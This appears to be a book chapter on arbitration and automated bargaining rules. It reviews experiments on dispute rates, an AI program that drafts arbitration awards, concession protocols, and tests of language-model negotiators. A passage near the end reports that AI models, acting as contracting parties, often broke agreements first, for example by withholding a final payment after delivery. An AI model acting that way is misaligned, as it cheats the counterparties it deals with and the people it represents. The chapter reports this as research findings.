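Critics of conventional arbitration usually complain that it discourages concessions. The parties expect the arbitrator to choose an outcome between their positions, so they concede less, which economists call the chilling effect. If the buyer offers 70, the seller asks for 90 and the arbitrator splits the difference, the price is 80. If the buyer had stuck to 50, the price would have been 70. Every concession of 1 costs the party that makes it 0.5, so both sides do best by staying at their opening positions.

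Awards often fall between the two offers, but this doesn't show that arbitrators split the difference. Bloom points out that the parties may have placed their offers on either side of the award they expected. An arbitrator who ignored the offers would then still seem to be compromising.

*The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1986) tried to separate the two explanations by asking practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases under both systems. In final-offer cases, the arbitrators' choices were consistent with picking the offer closer to the award they thought appropriate. They also had much the same idea of an appropriate award under both systems.

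In conventional cases, the offers affected the award, but less when they were far apart. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, conclude that parties can influence an award with their offers only up to a point. For example, an arbitrator might think 90 is fair and give equal weight to that figure and the midpoint of the offers. Offers of 60 and 100 then lead to an award of 85. If the buyer lowers the offer from 60 to 40, the midpoint falls from 80 to 70, but the award stays at 85 if the arbitrator reduces the weight on the offers to a quarter. This finding weakens the case for the chilling effect without ruling it out, since bargainers may still hold back if they wrongly expect the arbitrator to simply split the difference.

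Field evidence gives some support to both sides. Currie and McConnell's 1991 study of the Canadian public sector found more disputes where arbitration was available. Critics argued that the study had misclassified the rules for more than 30% of the negotiations, though its main results held when they corrected the classification. The historian Knut Borchardt blamed arbitration for high wages in Germany in the late 1920s. In his account, unions made excessive demands, employers offered nothing, and arbitrators awarded about half of what the unions wanted. Other historians have disputed this.

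American wage negotiations seem to end in agreement more often under final-offer arbitration, as Stevens hoped. This surprised Bazerman and Farber. They calculated from estimates of how real arbitrators decide that conventional arbitration should leave a wider range of acceptable settlements, the opposite of what the simple example suggests. Different beliefs about the arbitrator therefore can't fully explain why talks fail. Field comparisons are also hard to interpret because the places that adopt each system may differ in other ways.

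### The 1992 experiment

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992) reports a laboratory experiment that held everything fixed except the arbitration system. Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money by changing their demands until the demands matched or time ran out. They bargained first without an arbitrator, when both got nothing if they failed to agree, and then with one.

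The arbitrator was a computer that drew a "fair" award at random. It used the same distribution for conventional and final-offer arbitration, so the parties faced equal uncertainty about the fair award under both.

Disputes were much less common without arbitration than with it. The dispute rate was 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration than under the comparable conventional system, contrary to what Stevens had hoped. In conventional arbitration, people had fewer disputes when the award was less predictable, which suggests that risk encourages settlement.

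Arbitration also increased disputes in later experiments, but the results differ on which system is worse. The table includes three of these experiments. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) compared conventional arbitration with none. *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos, 2005) used human arbitrators. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) gave one side private information.

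| Experiment | Disputes without arbitration | Disputes with conventional arbitration | Disputes with final-offer arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Katok | 12% | 29% | not tested |
| Kritikos | about 10% | about 33% | slightly higher than without arbitration |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | not tested | 41% | 56% or 37%, depending on timing |

Bolton and Katok describe the increase they found as similar in size to the one in the 1992 experiment.

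Kritikos argues that a computer arbitrator can't produce the original chilling effect. Ashenfelter and colleagues told people that their bargaining could not influence the award, so nobody had a reason to hold back in the hope of a better split. With human arbitrators, Kritikos found the pattern Stevens predicted. Final-offer arbitration also made people follow the arbitrator's likely idea of fairness, and equal splits rose from less than half of cases to 80%. His experiment also used a shrinking sum and alternating offers, so the human arbitrators may not be the only reason for the different result.

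### A high dispute rate can still be worth having

Arbitration makes each dispute less harmful, though researchers usually treat a rise in disputes as one of its drawbacks. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, pairs who failed to agree on how to divide 100 chips lost all of them if there was no arbitrator, but only about 10 if there was one, since each person then got an average of 45.

Pairs without an arbitrator had a dispute rate of 12% and lost about 12 chips per negotiation, while pairs with one had a rate of 29% but lost only about 3. In this setting, arbitration would have to cause ten times as many disputes before it did more harm than good.

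This comparison counts only the chips. A voluntary agreement can use details that an arbitrator never learns, such as which jobs in a wage schedule matter most to each side. Frequent arbitration can still be wasteful if fees are high or if awards are much worse than the deals the parties would have reached.

### When the parties make their final offers

In most experiments, the parties negotiate first and submit final offers only if the talks fail. Dorobiala and colleagues point out that under the default rules of the American Arbitration Association, the parties instead exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves them time to settle.

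An experiment with 204 students compared the two versions over 1,530 negotiations. One player, the claimant, knew whether her case was strong or weak, and the other knew only that one case in three was strong. An arbitrator would award between $0.50 and $3.00 in a weak case and between $2.50 and $5.00 in a strong one. Each side would also pay $0.75 in costs.

Negotiations ended in a dispute 56% of the time when final offers came after the talks and 37% of the time when they came before. The second rate differed from the rate under conventional arbitration by only 4 points, which could easily be chance.

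The late offers seem to have caused trouble because they made refusing a settlement more attractive. Under conventional arbitration, a claimant with a weak case expects an award of $1.75, or $1.00 after costs, so she should accept anything above $1.00. With late final offers, the payer is likely to take a refusal as a sign that the case is strong and submit $2.50, so a claimant with a weak case expects $1.80 after costs. Many payers did not allow for this. 27% of their settlement offers in the late-offer version were between $1.00 and $1.79, which would have been enough for a weak claimant only under conventional arbitration.

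Timing might help explain why final-offer arbitration has done better in the field than in most laboratories. The rules also affect behaviour in ways that theory doesn't predict well. Combined arbitration, for example, was supposed to draw the two final offers together, but in Dickinson's *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, it led to more disputes than either conventional or final-offer arbitration.

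### The narcotic effect

The second common complaint is that people come to depend on arbitration. In 1963, the American labour secretary Willard Wirtz called it an "easy and habit forming release" from hard bargaining. Researchers later named this dependence the narcotic effect and usually tested for it by checking whether parties who had gone to arbitration once were more likely to go again.

Butler and Ehrenberg found such a pattern in 1981 when they reanalysed records of police and firefighter disputes, but only in the early years. Later, parties that had used the procedure became less likely to use it again. In a 1989 study, Lester found that police and firefighters in New Jersey increasingly settled without an award between 1978 and 1987, as they learned how the system and the other side worked.

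Bolton and Katok argue that this usual test is misleading, because bargainers also learn without an arbitrator. For example, American manufacturers and unions with more experience of each other have had fewer strikes. Arbitration could therefore have a narcotic effect even when dispute rates fall, if they would have fallen faster without arbitration.

In their experiment, 25 pairs bargained with an arbitrator and 25 without, each for 12 rounds with the same partner.

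| | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitration | 18.0% | 6.7% | 63% |
| Conventional arbitration | 36.7% | 22.0% | 40% |

Negotiators learned from their failures both with and without arbitration. By one estimate, each past dispute lowered the chance of another by 16 percentage points without arbitration and by 10 with it. Bolton and Katok conclude that arbitration slows learning but doesn't stop it.

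The evidence for slower learning is moderate. The difference was statistically significant under two of the three estimation methods, but in absolute terms the dispute rate fell further with arbitration, by 14.7 points compared with 11.3. It is much clearer that the arbitrated pairs had more disputes from the start, and dependence can't explain that difference because it appears in the first rounds.

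Dickinson's *Bargaining Outcomes with Double-Offer Arbitration* (2004) found a narcotic effect in both conventional and final-offer arbitration, but not in a system where each side submits two final offers.

### An AI program that drafts awards

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private disputes, began offering an "AI arbitrator". According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service handles two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The program drafts an award, but a human arbitrator makes the binding decision.

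National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Both sides agree to use the service and upload their arguments and evidence.
2. The association assigns a human arbitrator, to whom the parties can object.
3. The program summarises the case, and both sides check the summary for errors.
4. The arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, then has the program write a legal analysis and a proposed award.
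5. The arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues the final award.

The association trained the program on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. It estimates that the program cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25% compared with ordinary arbitration on documents alone. These figures come from the association's own early testing, and they don't show whether the awards are as good.

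To find out, the association could give the same files to the program and to several human arbitrators working separately. Human arbitrators make different awards in identical cases, so the association should compare the program's awards with the range of theirs rather than with a single correct answer. Running each case several times would measure the program's consistency, and the name-swapping test suggested for mediators would also help detect bias. Some of the human arbitrators should also see the draft before deciding, and others should not, because a draft could anchor the final decision much as an opening price does.

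In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a simulator, based on the same program, that lets one party submit its case and get a non-binding decision. If both sides got the same prediction and trusted it, they could settle on it before arbitration and save the fees, as in Crawford's case of a perfectly predictable arbitrator. If only one side used the simulator, it would know more about the likely award, and Dorobiala and colleagues' results suggest that such an imbalance can lead to disputes.

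A party could also run its case through the simulator repeatedly to find the wording that produces the best result. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, already advises lawyers to organise their submissions so that an AI program can read them easily, and to use the simulator for trial runs. Clear headings do no harm, but a party that learns to sway the program without better evidence can easily exaggerate its claim, and the human arbitrator would have to notice.

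Human review is also too expensive for small disputes. The average item in Anthropic's Project Deal sold for about $20. If two agents disagreed over whether a seller had described such an item accurately, half an hour of review at $60 an hour would cost $30, more than the item itself. A marketplace for agents would need to decide most disputes of this size automatically, perhaps with a small deposit from each side to discourage weak claims and appeals to a human for larger amounts. It would also need to keep the agents' messages and offers, since the people they represent may not know what their agents agreed to.

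### Who answers for an award

Lerner explains that in the association's procedure, the human arbitrator issues the award and is responsible for it. The losing side usually can't appeal just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside for reasons such as fraud, evident bias, serious misconduct, or the arbitrator exceeding her powers. Courts in other countries can refuse to enforce an award on the limited grounds listed in the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty.

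An arbitrator who uses an AI program gives the losing side new arguments against the award. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er expects parties to claim that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. They might also argue that enforcing the award would violate public policy if nobody had told them how much the program contributed. Er recommends that institutions disclose the program's role and training data, and warns that past awards may contain biases that the program would repeat.

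At least one such challenge has succeeded. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of excessive reliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no obvious errors, such as invented cases. An arbitrator who accepts an AI draft unchanged may have checked every step or barely read it, and the award looks the same either way. If arbitrators had to record their own view of the main issues before seeing the draft, and explain any later change, a court would have a record to examine.

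## Bargaining rules that reduce failure

Parties who use a mediator or an arbitrator have to pay that person and trust their judgement. Parties can also agree beforehand on rules that a simple program enforces. These rules can bring the two sides closer together, make it clear when they have a deal, or block a deal that loses money.

### A rule for who gives way

In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin describe a procedure for software agents called the monotonic concession protocol:

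1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If one agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have a deal.
3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other side.
4. If neither concedes, the talks end without a deal.

Under the monotonic concession protocol, agents can't take back a concession, so the talks can't oscillate. The protocol doesn't settle which agent should concede, so Rosenschein and Zlotkin used a strategy that goes back to the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930. Endriss (2006) notes in *Bilateral Negotiation* that Rosenschein and Zlotkin coined the names of the protocol and the strategy, but that the ideas are older.

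Each agent's willingness to risk conflict is

(gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal.

Each agent calculates the highest chance of a breakdown at which holding out is still worthwhile. The agent with the lower figure then concedes just enough to make the other agent's figure the lower one.

Suppose the seller in the running example has a cost of 40 and starts at 110, and the buyer has a ceiling of 120 and starts at 60. Each knows both limits, and all prices are multiples of 10.

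| Round | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Seller's willingness | Buyer's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 60 | 50/70 = 0.71 | 50/60 = 0.83 | Seller, to 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 30/50 = 0.60 | 30/60 = 0.50 | Buyer, to 80 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 10/40 = 0.25 | Seller, to 80 |

In the first round, the seller would gain 70 at its own price and 20 at the buyer's, so it would lose 71% of its gain by accepting the buyer's price. The buyer would lose 83% by accepting the seller's price, so the seller concedes. A price of 100 would only make the two percentages equal, so the seller drops to 90. In the second round, the buyer would lose a smaller percentage than the seller by giving in, so it moves to 80, which the seller accepts.

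The agents end at the Nash solution because the one whose proposal gives the smaller product of the two agents' gains always concedes. That product is 700 at a price of 110 and 1,200 at a price of 60. Each concession replaces the proposal that has the smaller product with one that has a larger product, until both agents reach the maximum.

An outside offer makes an agent tougher under this rule. If another customer will pay the seller 60, the buyer's opening offer gives the seller no gain. The seller's willingness to risk conflict then rises to 1, so the buyer has to concede first. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) likewise argue in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* that an automated negotiator with a good alternative can risk failure and aim higher.

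The rule works only if both agents follow it. A seller who refuses to concede in the first round gets nothing if the buyer also stands firm, as the rule requires. But a buyer who expects the refusal would rather pay 110 and gain 10 than get nothing. A program that makes the concessions for both agents removes the temptation to break the rule.

People may not need to see each other concede. *Concession Bargaining* reports experiments in which two people who knew all the payoffs had a limited number of attempts to agree on how to share a sum. In one version they had full feedback, in another they learned only that they had not agreed yet, and in a third they learned nothing about earlier attempts. The versions did not differ in how often the talks failed or in how efficient or unequal the agreements were.

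### Voting on changes to one draft

Two complete proposals are hard to compare when a contract has many terms, so in single-text bargaining the parties work on one draft. Someone suggests a small change, and it stays only if everyone votes for it. This gives the parties a specific text to ratify. Andric's five-party talks had no such text, even when private notebooks restored agreement.

But voting on one change at a time can miss good trades. Suppose two changes to a supply contract would affect the parties as follows.

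| Change | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Add weekend deliveries | +8 | −6 |
| Commit the buyer for a year | −6 | +10 |
| Both | +2 | +4 |

The seller vetoes the first change and the buyer vetoes the second, although both would gain from the pair.

In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) had simple software agents negotiate contracts with 100 yes-or-no clauses whose values depended on each other. Agents that accepted only improvements got stuck on mediocre contracts. Pairs that accepted some losses early and gradually became stricter found much better ones. But when a flexible agent met a strict one, the strict agent did better and the flexible one did worse, so each agent had a reason to be strict.

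The first draft also matters because its price is hard to change. If it sets a price of 110, the buyer will vote for a lower price and the seller will veto the reduction. No change to the price alone can pass, so the draft's author effectively chooses how the gains are split. The buyer's only protection is the right to reject the finished contract or to offer a concession on another term in exchange for a price cut.

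### Deadlines and fees

A deadline stops agents from haggling indefinitely, but it also gives power to whoever makes the last offer. If both sides in the running example know each other's limits and prices are in whole dollars, a seller who makes the last offer can get $119, while a buyer who makes it can pay just $41. If the limits are hidden, the last offer is risky because the other side may refuse it and there is no time left to make another.

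A fee for each round gives both sides a reason to settle quickly. But Rubinstein's 1982 paper shows how badly a fixed cost can distort the split. Suppose each refusal costs the buyer 1 and the seller 2, and they take turns making offers:

- When the seller proposes, the buyer can refuse, pay 1 and claim the whole surplus of 80 in the next round. The seller therefore has to give him 79.
- When the buyer proposes, he can claim all 80. A seller who refused would pay 2 to gain only 1 a round later.

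The price is 41 if the seller goes first and 40 if the buyer does, so a difference of 1 in the cost of waiting gives the buyer almost all the surplus. Fees can also prevent small deals. If a sale would create a surplus of only 3 and each side must pay 2 for a second round, that round would cost them 4 in total, more than the deal is worth.

### Offers in a fixed format

A program can also require every offer to follow a fixed format, as in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. Companies already connect agents through shared standards such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages and tasks between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools. Using these standards doesn't make the resulting deals efficient or fair.

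*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) introduces bargaining rules designed to run on top of A2A. Each offer must state the proposed split, its turn number and a deadline that neither side can change. A checking program returns an invalid message to its sender before the other side sees it.

The tests of these rules used two of Meta's open models, each bargaining with a copy of itself. The agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each row of the table covers 30 talks.

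| Model | Rules | Agreement rate | Average share of the maximum, in deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
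| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The format seems to raise the agreement rate, but the evidence is thin. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 conversations scored as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their scoring program missed, so the true rate was about 97%. With 30 talks per row, the remaining differences in agreement could easily be due to chance. They planned significance tests but report none.

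The format did little to help Llama 3.1 find the good trade, since its deals were on average barely better than an equal split. Llama 4 Scout improved more. Adding the checks made both models' results more consistent, though only slightly for Llama 4 Scout.

One of the rules may even hinder negotiation. To catch confused agents, it forbids an agent to make two offers in a row that are each worse for itself than the one before, unless it gives a reason. But in a price negotiation, two such offers are ordinary concessions.

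Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task in which three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs within six rounds. The agents succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. This shows that a strict format isn't enough when a task is too hard for small models, but because every version of the task mistakenly used the same strict format, the results don't show whether structure helps three parties.

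A fixed format also limits what the parties can agree on. If a form has fields only for price and quantity, the parties can't use it to agree on what happens when a delivery is late.

### Checks that block losses

A compulsory profit check is a program that calculates an agent's gain before a deal becomes binding and blocks the deal if the gain is negative. It would have stopped the buyer in Liang and Xu's experiment that mistook a loss for a small profit.

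The check needs the right limit. If a merchant leaves handling costs out of the limit, the program will approve sales that lose money. The check may also block a sale that loses money by itself but wins a valuable customer.

An owner can also misuse the check to make the kind of commitment Schelling described. If the buyer in the running example sets his agent's limit at 80 and the seller sets hers at 90, the agents can't agree on any price.

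### Strict rules in a simulated freight market

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament with rules like these, in which software agents representing shippers and carriers negotiated the price of transporting goods. Each negotiation lasted at most 12 turns, and an agent forfeited if it made an offer outside its limit or took back a concession. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, and a matching procedure then chose which of the agreed deals went ahead.

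Nine programs competed on both sides, including fixed concession rules, programs that searched for or calculated the best next offer, and programs trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. The table shows how four of them did as carriers when both sides had the same number of agents. The margin is the difference between the agreed price and the route's average reference price, and negotiations without a match count as zero.

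| Carrier | Negotiations ending in a match | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed concession rule | 93% | −$45.80 |
| Calculates its best offer from the opponent's trend | 80% | $83.50 |
| Imitates that program, with a learned rule for accepting | 79% | $98.50 |
| Reinforcement learning without rivals | 62% | $90.40 |

The fixed rule produced a match most often but on average earned less than the reference price. The profit check couldn't prevent this because the carriers' lower limit was below the reference price. On a $2,000 route, a carrier could go as low as $1,850.

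As a shipper, the same rule made an average profit of $1,094, which was not statistically significantly different from the best program's $1,125. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, the reinforcement-learning carrier's match rate fell from 62% to 16%, probably because it had learned in negotiations without rivals.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then tested nine open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in a smaller version of the market. They compared each model, in both roles, with the fixed rule and the second and third programs in the table. The models did significantly worse than those two stronger programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better.

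The models lost 10 of 18 comparisons against the fixed rule and won 4. Two of the wins came from models that rarely completed a deal, so they scored mostly zeros, which beat the fixed rule's negative average. Scoring a missed deal as zero can make an agent that hardly negotiates look better than one that accepts low prices.

Strict formats and time limits caused some of the failures. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost one negotiation because it tried three times to accept an offer while filling in a price field that had to stay empty. The 70-billion-parameter version, running on the researchers' single-GPU computer, usually took longer than the 90 seconds allowed, so it completed deals in only 2.5% of negotiations.

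The tournament doesn't show how current leading models would do. The language models were small or fairly old, each got one fixed prompt, and the prices were synthetic. All the researchers work for a company that develops automated freight-negotiation software, a conflict of interest they disclose.

Simple rules have done better in other settings. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe MiCRO, a strategy by Dave de Jonge that doesn't learn or try to model its opponent. It beat the strongest entrants from four editions of an international competition for negotiating agents. Each negotiation in those contests was isolated, so an agent didn't have to compete with rivals on its own side.

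### Payments that depend on what happens

Some talks fail because the parties disagree about the future. Suppose a toy maker offers a retailer the rights to a new game. The rights are worth 100 to the retailer if the game sells well and 20 if it doesn't. The toy maker puts the chance of success at 80%, while the retailer puts it at 20%. Another buyer has offered the toy maker 50.

The retailer expects the rights to be worth 36, less than the toy maker's other offer of 50, so no fixed price suits both. But they could agree on a contingent contract, in which the retailer pays 80 if the game sells well and 10 if it doesn't. By its own estimate, the retailer can expect to gain 12. The toy maker expects to receive 66, which is 16 more than the other offer.

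The retailer can also infer from the toy maker's acceptance that the toy maker doesn't know the game to be bad. If it did, it would expect to get little more than 10 and would take the other buyer's 50.

However, the contract is partly a bet, so two people can agree to it even if it leaves them worse off. If the true chance of success is 20%, the rights are worth 36 to the retailer, and the toy maker has given up a sale for 50. Together they lose 14 on average, although both expected to gain. The deal creates value only if the true chance is above 37.5%.

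The payments can also change how people behave. If the retailer had to pay 95 for a success and 10 for a failure, it would gain 5 from a success but 10 from a failure, so it might put the game on the bottom shelf. Both sides need a measure of sales that neither can falsify.

### Language models write a catering contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would use such clauses. A customer and a caterer negotiated a contract for pizza, pasta and soup over eleven weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. In four of the six versions of the game, ingredient prices changed at random, part of an order could fail to arrive, and stored ingredients could spoil. Only the caterer knew how likely these problems were.

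Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine combinations of customer and caterer, three times in each version. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts were not mutually beneficial. In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, every pair's contracts benefited both sides on average. In the two versions with high uncertainty, this was true of only three of the nine pairs in one version and seven in the other.

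None of the contracts included a contingency clause, such as one letting the caterer substitute another dish or make up a shortage the following week. The instructions required an exact quantity and payment for every week, which may have steered the models towards fixed terms. The models added contingency clauses when Sajja and colleagues suggested them, but the contracts hardly became more reliable.

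A simple concession rule did better than the models. Each agent started with an ambitious target for its gain and lowered it as the deadline approached. It accepted any offer that met the current target, and otherwise proposed a random variation on the other side's last offer that did. If t is the share of the time that has passed, the target is

minimum + (opening target − minimum) × (1 − t^0.2).

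With an opening target of 80 and a minimum of 0, the target falls to about 30 after a tenth of the time and 10 at the halfway point, so the agents made most of their concessions early.

Contingency clauses can't explain the rule's advantage, because its contracts had none either. The comparison also favours the rule, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many different minimum targets and kept only the best reliable contracts, whereas they report each pair of models' average over three negotiations. The rule's results therefore show how good its contracts can be, but not how well it would usually do.

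Telling the models to accept only contracts they expected to benefit from had no significant effect. A compulsory check might work better, but it would have to estimate the cost of spoiled and missing ingredients, and the customer didn't have that information.

A good contract helps only if both sides keep it. In a separate test with ready-made contracts and a cooperative partner, GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer was the first to break the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Claude Opus 5 as the caterer broke it first in 42%. Instructing the models not to break contracts, or telling them they might lose future business, greatly reduced these breaches but also lowered their earnings.

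The prospect of future business can make keeping a contract worthwhile. Suppose a caterer's customer gains 100 from each contract that both sides keep. If she withholds the last payment, she gains 120, but the caterer never deals with her again. She does better by paying if she values a gain from the next contract at least a sixth as much as the same gain now. If there will be only one contract, a third party could hold the last payment until the food arrives.

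### How parties can game the rules

The main objection to all these rules is that the parties can manipulate them. The Zeuthen rule leads to a price of 80 when both sides know each other's limits. If the agents have to report their limits instead, the seller can claim a cost of 60 and raise the price to 90. The buyer can respond by claiming a ceiling of 80, which lowers the price to 70. If the seller then claims a cost of 85, there is no deal. Traders misstate their values in the sealed-bid game because of the same temptation.

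Rules can prevent lying in special cases. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) studied agents that divide jobs among themselves and might hide some or invent others. They proved that, for one class of these problems, an agent gains nothing by lying if a lottery decides which agent does all the work.

Agents don't always follow such incentives, though. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran auctions in which the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was always a best strategy. With a true value of 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The right bidder still won every time, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the difference.

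Rules can also lead to an unfair split, as the round fee and the one-sided first draft do. The Zeuthen rule is less arbitrary, but a party with no good alternative still gets a worse price under it. No voluntary, unsubsidised rule can guarantee every beneficial trade when the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem hold. Contingent payments and proof of private facts can help only where someone can verify the facts.

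These objections are weaker against rules that prevent mistakes. A clear format for offers and a correctly set profit check can help both sides without either revealing its limit. Rules that set the price are easier to exploit, because they depend on what the parties report or on which side can wait longer.

Some markets could also do much better within the theoretical limit. Larsen's used-car dealers, for example, lost far more than the theorem requires. Letting the seller make one final offer would recover most of that loss, but it would leave buyers worse off.
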